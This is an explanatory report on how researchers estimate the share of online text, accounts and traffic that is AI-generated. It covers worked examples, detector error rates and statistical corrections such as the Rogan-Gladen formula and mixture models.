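# Estimating how much online content and activity is AI-generated

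## What is being counted when we ask how much is AI-generated?

Large language models, which are programs that write text, have been widely available since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of their output ends up in web pages, reviews and social media posts, and researchers, companies and platforms have tried to estimate how much online content is AI-generated. Many of them also estimate how many accounts and how much internet traffic are automated, a question that predates these models. Published answers range from about 1% to more than half. Some of that range comes from errors made by detectors, the programs that label a text, image or account as AI-made or human. Much of it would remain even if detectors were perfect, because researchers often count different things.

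In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, a user of the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe posted a long essay claiming that most of the internet is fake. According to The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?*, the essay put the internet's death around 2016 or early 2017 and described what remained as "empty and devoid of people". The full "dead internet" theory is a conspiracy theory in which the US government uses bots to manipulate the population. Tiffany (2021), in *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*, brought it to a wide readership, starting with a set of Twitter accounts that posted almost the same sentence about hating texting and collected between 16,000 and 48,000 likes each time. Without the conspiracy, the theory is an empirical claim that bots and AI produce most of what is online, which nobody can check until someone specifies what is being counted.

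Others want the number for practical reasons. *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty* (Moore, 2023) describes how a platform's user count drives its advertising income and its value to investors, which is why Elon Musk could cite Twitter's bots in 2022 as grounds for abandoning his purchase of the company. Users worry about false information. In a survey of about 300 US adults for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 75% leaned towards agreeing that they meet it more often as AI content spreads, though the study found no significant sign of this in its own web samples. Companies that train language models take much of their text from the public web. If earlier models wrote a growing part of it, later ones may learn to write like them, and some researchers expect quality to degrade as this repeats, an effect they call model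 collapse.

### A platform with 1,000 accounts

Suppose a small social platform has 1,000 accounts. People run 950 of them and post once a day each. Language models run the other 50 and post ten times a day each. AI accounts are 5% of the total but publish 34% of the day's posts (500 of 1,450).

Bots can make up a small share of a platform's users but a much larger share of its content. In *Bots Likely Not A Big Part of Twitter's Audience*, the web analytics company Similarweb accepted Twitter's figure that 5% of daily users are bots, but estimated that bots produce 21% to 29% of the content. Similarweb estimated that only 19% of daily users post anything, so for every 5 posting bots there are 19 posting humans, and 5 out of 24 is 21%. The 29% figure assumes that each bot also posts 1.57 times as much as a person.

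Studies of the web mostly count pages, and a page can hold many people's writing. Suppose the platform displays posts in threads of ten, so a day's posts fill 145 pages. If the AI accounts talk only to one another, their posts fill 50 pages, or 34% of the total. If they scatter their replies evenly, every page holds three or four AI posts, so 100% of pages contain AI text. A page count therefore depends on how the AI text clusters and on the rule for judging a mixed page. Dolezal and colleagues judge a page by its longest paragraph. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, score the page's main text as a single document, including comment threads.

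Companies that measure traffic count requests, the messages a browser, app or other program sends to ask a server for a page or file. If each of the 950 human accounts sends 20 requests a day, and each of the 50 AI accounts sends 400 because it constantly checks for something to reply to, the AI accounts send 20,000 of the 39,000 requests, or 51%. Request counts are a poor measure of authorship, since a search engine's crawler can fetch millions of pages without writing anything. But both figures are correct, so someone who thinks the internet is dead can quote the 51% of requests, while the platform can quote the 5% of accounts.

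### Everything, everything new, or everything seen

The 34% is AI's share of one day's posts, so it measures the flow, which is what people and programs published in a recent period. The stock is everything that exists, including what people wrote before the AI accounts arrived. Suppose only people posted for the first 1,000 days and the AI accounts joined 100 days ago. The platform now holds 1,045,000 human posts and 50,000 AI posts, so AI's share of the stock is 4.6%. That share can rise even if use of AI is steady. After another 100 days at the same posting rates, it reaches 8.1%, while AI's share of the flow is still 34%.

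Old web pages stay up for years, so the AI-generated share of all pages online can be much lower than the share of newly published ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026 but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The share among new pages is harder to estimate because Pew could find a publication date on only 10% to 15% of its pages, and dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

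A stock also shrinks when accounts are deleted, which can change the estimated share of bots. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (Varol, 2022) estimated from one archive of tweets that 8.6% of the accounts that still existed were bots. Scoring every account as it looked when it tweeted raised the estimate to 16.5%, and assuming that every deleted account was a bot raised it to about 20%.

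Exposure is the AI-made share of what a feed, a search engine or a friend shows to readers, which can differ from the AI-made share of the stock or the flow. If each AI post on the invented platform gets 5 views and each human post gets 100, AI posts collect 2,500 of 97,500 views, under 3%. If each AI post gets 200 views instead, and human posts still get 100, AI posts collect just over half. Account and post counts can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

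The evidence is mixed, but AI's share of attention can match or exceed its share of posts. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) scored about a million LinkedIn posts for AI writing and compared posts by the same author. Those with more AI involvement drew slightly more reactions and comments, about 1.5% more for each 0.1 increase on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because they were longer and had fewer links. These are posts by people who use AI, and reactions are only a proxy for views.

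Across the web as a whole, AI text seems to make up a smaller share of what people see than of the pages that exist. Nobody has view counts for every site, so Visokay and colleagues use links as a substitute. They weight each site by PageRank, which can be read as the share of time a person clicking links at random would spend there. From 2019 to 2026, the roughly 900 most-linked domains held 4.2% of pages but 30.2% of that weight. AI text is also rarer on them: it appeared on 11.6% of their pages in August 2026, against 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites. A random clicker is a crude model of a reader, since real people arrive through search engines and apps.

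### Written, edited or merely automated

So far, a model has written every AI post on the invented platform from start to finish. Now suppose that 190 of the 950 people ask a chatbot to polish their daily post before they publish it. The number of AI accounts stays the same, and a model still writes 34% of posts from start to finish. But a model writes or revises 690 of the 1,450 posts, which is 48%.

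Or suppose the 50 automated accounts contain no language model, only a script that posts the temperature from a weather station. They are still bots, meaning accounts or clients that software operates, and they still make up 5% of accounts and 34% of posts, but none of their text is AI-generated. Pew Research Center studied simple bots like these on Twitter in 2018, and defined them as accounts that post or interact automatically "without direct human input". People also commonly post AI text without being bots, by pasting in a chatbot's answer.

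This report calls text AI-generated when a model wrote all or most of it, and AI-edited when a model revised a person's writing. Researchers draw the line in different places. Dolezal and colleagues sort text into AI-generated, AI-assisted and human, and combine the first two for their main figure. Bestvater and colleagues report a single class of pages that AI wrote or substantially edited, and Visokay and colleagues also combine model-generated and model-revised text. The boundary is vaguer for images and audio. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) told its survey participants to treat content as partially AI-generated if AI had added, replaced or removed parts of existing material, which would include a holiday photograph with a stranger erased from the background.

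The choice has large effects. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with current models. One detector flagged 94% of them and the other 34%. The models had produced about three-quarters of the words in a typical text, so either "AI-generated" or "AI-edited" is a defensible label. A detector that looks for wholly machine-written text will not flag many such documents.

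### Terms for measuring

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a given property at a given time. Two examples are AI accounts as a share of all accounts on a platform today and AI-edited posts as a share of this month's posts, which have different denominators. Researchers seldom examine a whole population, so they draw a sample from a sampling frame, the list or archive from which they can pick items. Items missing from the frame can't enter the sample, however large it is.

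Ground truth is knowledge of how an item was really made, obtained without relying on the detector under test. The mixed essays above came with it, because the people who collected them recorded how much of each text a model had produced. With ground truth for a set of items, anyone can lay the truth against the detector's verdicts. Here is an invented detector at work on one day's 1,450 posts, with no chatbot polishing to complicate matters:

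| | Detector flags the post | Detector leaves it unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Human | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 495 | 955 | 1,450 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly AI-made items that the detector flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly human items that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or 10%. The flagged share is the raw proportion of all items that the detector flags, here 495 of 1,450, or 34.1%.

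That is close to the true prevalence of 34.5%, but only because the detector's errors happened to nearly cancel. It missed 100 AI posts and wrongly flagged 95 human ones. If all 50 AI accounts were offline for a day, the same detector would still flag 95 of the 950 remaining posts, and an analyst who didn't correct for false positives would report that 10% of the platform's posts were AI-generated.

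### Why nobody can simply count

Visokay and colleagues describe the web as "not an enumerable population at any point in time", meaning that there is no complete list of pages to sample from. They instead use Common Crawl, a public archive that has scanned the web regularly since 2008, which they consider the best frame available. It omits pages behind logins, content inside apps and sites that block crawlers, and so excludes many of the large social platforms. They also exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, because detectors do badly on short passages, and this removes 42% of the archive's page captures. Their estimate is therefore of the prevalence of AI text in the longer pages that a crawler can reach.

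Platforms do have lists of their accounts. Varol notes that Twitter held a record of every account ever created, while an outside researcher with ordinary developer access could stream about 1% of public tweets and would never see an account that only followed others. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, whose group built the bot detector Botometer, write in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022) that outsiders also lack the IP addresses and phone numbers that help expose fake accounts. But the companies do not know the answer either. Moore points out that for years most of them asked new users for little more than a name and an email address, and that they disagree on what a user is. Facebook wanted one account per real person, whereas Twitter allowed several per person and also allowed automated accounts.

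Even with a complete list of accounts, any count would have to classify each one as human or automated, including those that switch between a person and a program, which researchers call cyborgs. Yang and Menczer describe users who lend their login details to organisations that post on their behalf, and spammers who mix in ordinary posts as cover.

Counts are most likely to miss the producers with the most to hide. Some post in bulk and then delete everything, and others run groups of accounts that each look normal until somebody compares them. Facebook's statistics show how this can mislead. From late 2017 to early 2021, the company acted on an average of 1.3 billion fake accounts a quarter and said it had found 99.5% of them before any user reported them. Moore established that this total includes only the accounts that Facebook or its users had caught. The 99.5% therefore doesn't measure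 the share of all fake accounts that Facebook detected, and a platform that caught only one in ten could publish the same figure.

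## Can a detector's count be corrected for its mistakes?

If a researcher knows how often a detector misses AI posts and how often it wrongly flags human ones, a short formula turns the flagged share into the true share. Knowing the error rates is harder. Researchers can measure the false positives of current detectors fairly well, but they can usually measure misses only on AI text they produced themselves.

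### How accurate the best detectors are

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, along with RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on the output of an early language model. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, drawn from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in content and length. Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the human passages in every genre, and missed at most 2% of the AI passages from any model in any genre. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% of human passages and missed up to 7% of AI passages, and OriginalityAI's highest rates were 2.2% and 4.5%. RoBERTa wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, which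 made it useless for this task.

These are best-case figures. A detector gives each text a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a text counts as AI. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold that best separated human from AI passages in the same corpus they used to measure the errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. Someone scanning the web can't tune thresholds this way because they don't know which texts are AI. When Jabarian and Imas used a threshold of 0.5 for everything, Pangram's results barely changed, but OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4. The company GPTZero objects that the study read the wrong field of its software's output and says its detector came first when it repeated the test, but it is describing its own product.

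Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test in 2026 with newer models and a harder kind of AI text. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Epoch AI then had three models generate 297 passages from prompts of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. Pangram missed none of these, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

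In the third condition, Epoch AI showed the model five real passages by one of the 99 authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the resulting pieces, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each detector missed about a quarter or more of the scientific passages, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote. Rewriting an AI text, by hand or with software, also generally lowers the chance that a detector flags it.

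Other tests gave similar results on the easy cases. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and a set of AI texts by recent models, and both detectors got every one right. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, tested several detectors on human writing only. Some made no mistakes and others failed on every text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. A test like that can expose a bad detector, but a program that never flagged anything would pass it.

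The highest miss rates come from a study of scientific abstracts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and then expanded them into a new paragraph. Nakajima and Mizuno ran the results through the same version of Pangram that Epoch AI had tested. Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that was the newest in the study. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a miss only when Pangram called a text fully human-written, which is a more lenient standard for Pangram than Epoch AI's.

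Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. One trained on rewrites by Meta's older models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4%. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors from the same company, a detector trained only on those predecessors still caught at least 85%. So a detector's sensitivity can stay high through several model releases and then fall sharply with the next. The two exceptions, Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, were also the versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. That may be why the detectors trained on predecessors failed on them, though the study shows only a correlation. The difference in vocabulary doesn't explain Pangram's misses, since Pangram missed GPT-5 least.

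### Short texts and shared authorship

A 500-word passage is long by the standards of social media. Many detectors average some measure over a text's tokens, the word pieces that language models process. An average over fewer tokens varies more by chance, so more human texts land on the wrong side of the threshold. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) calculate that a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens will wrongly flag 12% at 50 tokens, if the average human score doesn't change with length.

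Binoculars, an open-source detector that compares how predictable a text is to two related language models, wrongly flags more human passages as they get shorter. A threshold that should flag 5% of human passages flagged 17% of them at 50 tokens and 29% at 10. A simpler detector flagged only 1% at 10 tokens, because its scores for human text shift as passages get shorter. Setting a separate threshold for each length brings the false-positive rate back to 5%, but then Binoculars catches 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10.

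Commercial detectors do better on short text. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human passages under 50 words in any genre. GPTZero, however, missed 13% to 20% of the short reviews and blog posts that Gemini had written, and OriginalityAI gave no score for some passages. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut essays from about 300 words to 50, and every detector it tested got worse as the essays got shorter. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, while those it classified correctly averaged 421.

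When a person and a model have both worked on a text, it can be unclear what counts as a detector's mistake. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked a model to improve the prose of human-written abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. GPTZero's 38% is a low sensitivity if a researcher is counting AI-edited text, but a very high false-positive rate if the researcher is counting only AI-generated text.

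Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write with a model in an editor that logged every edit and every contribution by the model. They kept 362 texts, in which the model had produced about half the tokens on average. They set the cutoff between human and AI text at half the tokens, so a text with 40% AI tokens counted as human. By that rule, GPTZero wrongly flagged 11.5% of the human texts and Pangram 15.5%, far above the near-zero rates that both achieve on writing with no AI in it. They also counted any verdict of "mixed" as a flag, so some of these errors are probably cases where a detector correctly identified AI text in a document that the rule counted as human.

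### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose an analyst does have a sensitivity and a specificity for the texts at hand. The flagged share is then the sum of two groups. One is the AI texts that the detector catches, which make up the true share times the sensitivity. The other is the human texts that it wrongly flags, which make up the human share times the false-positive rate:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

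Multiplying out the second term and collecting everything that contains the true share gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first part is what the detector would flag if no AI text existed. The bracket at the end is how much the flagged share rises for each point of true share. Subtracting the first part and dividing by the bracket gives the formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

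true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

On the invented platform with 1,450 posts a day, the detector had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and flagged 34.1% of them. The formula gives (0.341 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.241 / 0.70, or about 34.4%, which matches the true 34.5% apart from rounding.

Now take a detector that flags 12% of a sample of web pages and has a sensitivity of 0.72. The answer depends heavily on its specificity:

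| Specificity | Calculation | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 / 0.71 | 15.5% |
| 0.97 | 0.09 / 0.69 | 13.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.62 | 3.2% |

With a specificity of 0.90, the detector would flag 10% of a web that contained no AI text, so only 2 of the 12 percentage points can be evidence of AI text. When AI text is rare, even small differences between high specificities matter. If the detector flags 2% of pages, a specificity of 1.00 implies a true share of 2.8%, and 0.99 implies 1.4%. Telling these two specificities apart takes a lot of human text. A detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts could still have a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the sample size.

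The formula can also return a negative share. If the detector with a specificity of 0.90 flags 8% of pages, the result is −0.02 / 0.62, or −3.2%. Chance can cause this when the true share is near zero and the sample is small. A strongly negative result means the detector makes fewer false positives on these pages than the analyst assumed. Analysts commonly replace negative results with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. This is harmless for a single figure. But doing it for many small groups and then averaging their results gives too high a number, because it removes only the errors that fall below zero.

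Correcting a figure also widens its margin of error. If the detector flagged 120 of 1,000 pages, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 14%. With a specificity of 0.97, the formula divides by 0.69, which turns the range into roughly 10% to 16%. This range assumes the error rates are known exactly. If the 0.97 came from 6 wrong flags on 200 human texts, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%, and the corrected share anywhere from 15.0% down to 8.5%. Those figures don't yet include sampling error in the pages or uncertainty about the sensitivity.

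The study comparing paper reviewers used simulation to account for uncertainty in the detector's error rates. It had measured sensitivity on 70 labelled pairs and specificity on 94. Each of 10,000 simulation rounds resampled the papers, drew new values for both error rates and applied the correction formula again. The spread of the 10,000 results gave the interval.

The widening is severe for a weak detector. At 10 tokens, Binoculars flags 10.5% of AI text and 5% of human text, so the formula divides by the difference, 0.055, which multiplies every error by 18. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case, an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in AI agents' conversations. When such a judge flags 10% of cases, the formula puts the true share anywhere from 29% to 56%. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and in that case the formula can't return more than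 zero, however many faults there were.

### Error rates from one place, applied in another

The arithmetic is sound, but it requires the detector's error rates on the texts that the analyst is studying. Most analysts have to use error rates from a benchmark instead.

Nakajima and Mizuno's results show how much a corrected count depends on which AI model people used. Suppose Pangram flags 12% of a year's abstracts and its false positives are rare enough to ignore. If everyone who used AI used GPT-5, the sensitivity is 93.5% and the true share is 12.8%. If they all used Muse-Glimmer, the sensitivity is 20.2% and the true share is 59%. Real authors use an unknown mixture of models, so the right sensitivity lies somewhere in between and changes as people switch models. The flagged share could therefore fall from one year to the next while the true share rose.

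The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Pangram missed 45.2% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. If researchers in both fields used AI for 20% of their abstracts, Pangram would flag about 11% in the first field and 15% in the second. An analyst who corrected both counts with the same sensitivity would report a difference that doesn't exist.

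The false positive rate also varies with the kind of text. Janga and Zhan set one threshold for a simple detector on a pool of 50-token human texts, and the detector flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. An analyst who measured specificity on news and applied it to Wikipedia would count most of the Wikipedia false positives as AI text. In their study of web pages, Visokay and colleagues try to limit this error by estimating specificity separately for different languages, text lengths and kinds of domain.

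Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. *Catching One in Five*, for example, measured sensitivity per type of fault, although sensitivity per turn of conversation was needed. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026), Pangram flagged the full texts of 57.9% of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had already flagged. Many of their authors may have used AI mainly for the abstract, so an error rate for abstracts can't be applied to whole papers.

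Detectors also change, so measured error rates can go out of date. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that both Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno had tested.

### Text from before ChatGPT

An analyst can measure a detector's false-positive rate on older text instead of borrowing a rate from elsewhere. Almost no text from before November 2022 came from a language model, so whatever a detector flags in it is almost certainly a mistake. To study new Wikipedia articles, for example, an analyst can run the detector on old ones and get a false-positive rate for that site, genre and typical length, without anyone having to read or label the articles.

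Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, covering three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have affected them and three after. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the early essays. In the 2025 cycle it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. Isley and colleagues found no sign in the early essays of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants, although a common worry about detectors is that they wrongly flag people writing in a second language.

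The control can also help interpret differences between fields. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of Karr and colleagues' 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 15% overall, 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Because Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, false positives could explain only a small part of the 26.6% unless theologians have changed how they write. Karr and colleagues nevertheless take the gap between chemistry and theology as a sign that detectors treat fields unevenly.

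That exception is the method's main assumption, that the detector wrongly flags human text today at the same rate as older human text. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its habits, which would raise the false-positive rate above the old one. Old text may also be unusually easy to flag by mistake, which would make the old rate too high for new text. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, point out that Binoculars tends to flag text on which its own language models trained, and those models had trained on Wikipedia. Visokay and colleagues, who also use old web pages as a control, let the error rates in their model drift after the control period.

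A detector's misses are harder to measure than its false alarms, because there was never a time when every page on a site came from a model. To measure sensitivity, a researcher has to produce AI text or collect some of known origin, and so has to choose the models, the prompts and the amount of human editing. These choices can change the measured miss rate. In Epoch AI's test, the same detector missed none of the passages in one condition and 10% in another. Brooks and colleagues declined to estimate misses because they would have had to simulate all the ways Wikipedia's authors might use a model. Planting AI texts among real ones would give a known number of AI texts to detect, but a researcher would still have to choose which texts to plant.

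Brooks and colleagues reported a lower bound instead. They set GPTZero's threshold to flag about 1% of English Wikipedia articles from before March 2022, then ran it on 2,909 articles from August 2024. It flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%, and subtracting the 1% left 4.36%. This is a lower bound because missed AI articles can only reduce the flagged share. The true share would be about 6% if GPTZero caught 72% of the AI articles, and about 11% if it caught 40%.

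The bound holds only if false positives are no more common among new articles than among old ones. Brooks and colleagues considered whether years of editing might have made old articles look more human than new ones, and found that articles with more edits had slightly higher AI scores. This would make the control too strict and the lower bound too low. Some of the flagged articles were machine translations, labelled as such by their authors. Whether those count as AI-generated again depends on the definition.

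Elazar and Antoniak applied the full formula with the miss rate set to zero. The preprint server arXiv had announced in October 2025 that it would stop accepting unpublished review papers in computer science because so many seemed to be AI-generated, and Elazar and Antoniak wanted to check that claim. They used Pangram and a second method called Alpha, which estimates the AI share of a whole group of papers from word patterns. As a control, they ran both on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share was close to zero. Pangram flagged none. Alpha's estimate was 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for others. Review papers evidently use more of the words that raise Alpha's estimate.

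They therefore corrected the figure for each type of paper using that type's own control. With the miss rate at zero, the formula becomes (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate). If Alpha flagged 30% of review papers, the corrected share would be 19.4%. Using the false-positive rate for other papers would give 28.6% and exaggerate the gap between reviews and other papers. After correction, Alpha's estimate of the AI share of computer science papers from 2023 to 2025 was 21.4% for reviews and 14.0% for other papers. Other papers still account for most of the AI-generated ones because there are far more of them.

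Setting the miss rate to zero pushes the estimate down, for the same reason as subtracting does. The difference between the two is tiny, as the earlier example shows. Here the detector flags 12% of new pages and 3% of old ones:

| What the analyst does | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|
| Reports the flagged share | 12.0% |
| Subtracts the old flagged share | 9.0% |
| Uses the formula with no misses | 9.3% |
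| Uses the formula with a sensitivity of 0.72 | 13.0% |
| Uses the formula with a sensitivity of 0.40 | 24.3% |

If the sensitivity is 0.72, the uncorrected 12% is closer to the truth than either of the cautious corrections, because missed AI pages and wrongly flagged human pages partly cancel out. The corrected figures still have an advantage because, if the control is sound, an analyst knows that 9% is too low, whereas the uncorrected 12% could be too high or too low.

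### Checking a random sample by hand

An analyst can instead base the estimate on a random sample, have people determine the true label of each item, and use the detector only to make the estimate more precise. In 2022, Twitter's staff inspected a random sample of about 100 accounts a day to estimate how many of its counted users were bots. The statistician Thomas Lumley explained in StatsChat's *Counting bots better* (2022) how a detector could make this kind of estimate more precise.

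Lumley imagines a magic box that labels any account "Bot" or "Not", with no way to know how it works or whether to trust it. It labels 15,696,969 of Twitter's 217 million daily users as bots, or 7.2%. Separately, staff check 1,000 random accounts by hand and find 54 bots. That sample alone gives an estimate of 5.4%, with a 95% interval from 4.0% to 6.8%.

The box's labels for the same 1,000 accounts show how far to trust it. It calls 74 of them bots, and 50 of those really are. Among the 926 that it clears, 4 are bots. So a bot label is right 68% of the time, and about 0.4% of the cleared accounts are bots. Applying those shares to all of Twitter gives:

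- 68% of the 7.2% that the box labels as bots, which is 4.9% of all accounts
- 0.4% of the 92.8% that it clears, which is another 0.4%

The total is 5.3%, and the interval narrows to between 4.4% and 6.2%. Without the box, the staff would have had to check about 2,600 accounts to get an interval that narrow. Statisticians call this use of the box post-stratification.

The detector can't do much harm here, because the analyst doesn't assume that any of its labels are correct. If it labelled accounts at random, the share of bots would be about the same among the accounts it labelled as bots and the rest, and the estimate would be no better or worse than the hand count. The error rates also come from a random sample of the accounts being studied, so the analyst doesn't have to borrow them from elsewhere. With enough effort, the staff can improve the sample too. Lumley suggests checking 500 accounts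 that the detector labels as bots and 500 that it doesn't. If the share of bots in each group stayed the same, this would narrow the interval to about 4.7% to 5.9%.

The method fails if the checkers can't tell which accounts are bots, because it estimates the share of accounts that they would call bots if they looked at all of them. A platform's staff can look at an account's posting history, IP addresses and phone numbers, but when they check a single text, they may have nothing to look at except the text.

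Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to rate how likely it was that essays were AI-written. GPTZero agreed with the officers on about 70% of the essays they put on the human side of the scale and about 68% of those they put on the AI side. Suppose human checkers are right 70% of the time about both human and AI posts, and 10% of the posts on a site are AI-generated. The checkers will correctly label 7% of all posts as AI and wrongly label another 27%, for a total of 34%. Checking more posts only makes the analyst more certain of the 34%, and a perfect detector judged against these checkers would seem to be wrong about 30% of posts.

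Some readers do much better. Jabarian and Imas consider human review too slow for screening at scale, but they cite research in which people with a lot of experience of AI text identified it reliably. Such readers could check a random sample of 1,000 posts. The analyst would still have to choose which AI texts to test them on and measure how often they miss AI text.

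## Can the share be estimated without judging any single text?

Language models use some words much more often than people do. In peer reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, the word "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as in earlier reviews. The word doesn't prove that a model wrote any particular review, but a shift of that size across 28,000 reviews is evidence that models were used to write some of them.

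Two methods use such shifts to estimate AI's share of a collection without labelling any document. The mixture method compares the collection with reference samples of human and AI text. The excess vocabulary method compares it with what people wrote before ChatGPT.

### The mixture method

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treat a collection as a blend. Each sentence comes either from people, who produce sentence x with probability P(x), or from a model, which produces it with probability Q(x). If α is the AI share, the probability of sentence x is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). Multiplying these probabilities across all sentences gives the likelihood of the whole collection, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

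log-likelihood of α = sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

The estimate is the α that makes this sum largest, which is the blend under which the observed text was most likely.

Suppose only one word matters, and it appears in 10% of human sentences and 50% of AI sentences. (Real marker words are much rarer.) In a collection of 100 sentences, 18 contain the word. If a share α of sentences is AI-generated, a sentence contains the word with probability 0.1 + 0.4α and lacks it with probability 0.9 − 0.4α, so the log-likelihood is 18 × log(0.1 + 0.4α) + 82 × log(0.9 − 0.4α).

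| AI share α | Sentences expected to contain the word | Log-likelihood | Likelihood relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −50.09 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 14 | −47.76 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 18 | −47.14 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 22 | −47.63 | 0.61 |
| 40% | 26 | −48.94 | 0.17 |

The best fit is 20%. With a single word, the method is the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the word serving as a crude detector that has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.20. A share of 10% or 30% would produce the observed count more than half as often as a share of 20% would, so 100 sentences are far too few for a precise estimate.

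The full method uses every adjective except technical terms. Liang and colleagues measure each adjective's frequency, meaning the share of sentences that contain it, in human and AI reference sentences. P(x) is the product of the human frequencies of the adjectives in the sentence and one minus the human frequency of each adjective absent from it. Q(x) is the same product with the AI frequencies. This assumes that words occur independently of one another, which isn't true of real sentences, so the method needs testing on collections whose AI share is known.

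### Tests on known mixtures

Liang and colleagues used ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022 as human reference text. For the AI reference, they gave GPT-4 the papers and the review instructions and had it write reviews. They then mixed AI reviews with other reviews from before ChatGPT, varying the AI share from 0% to 25%, and estimated that share. Across three conferences, no estimate was more than 2.4 percentage points off.

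They also ran four detectors on the same mixtures, one sentence at a time, and counted the flagged sentences. RADAR, Deepfake Text Detect and Fast-DetectGPT were existing tools. The fourth was a classifier that Liang and colleagues built from the language model BERT and trained on the same reference texts. These are the results for ICLR reviews:

| True AI share | Mixture method | RADAR | Deepfake Text Detect | Fast-DetectGPT | BERT classifier |
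|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 99.3% | 0.2% | 11.3% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 99.4% | 0.2% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 18.8% |

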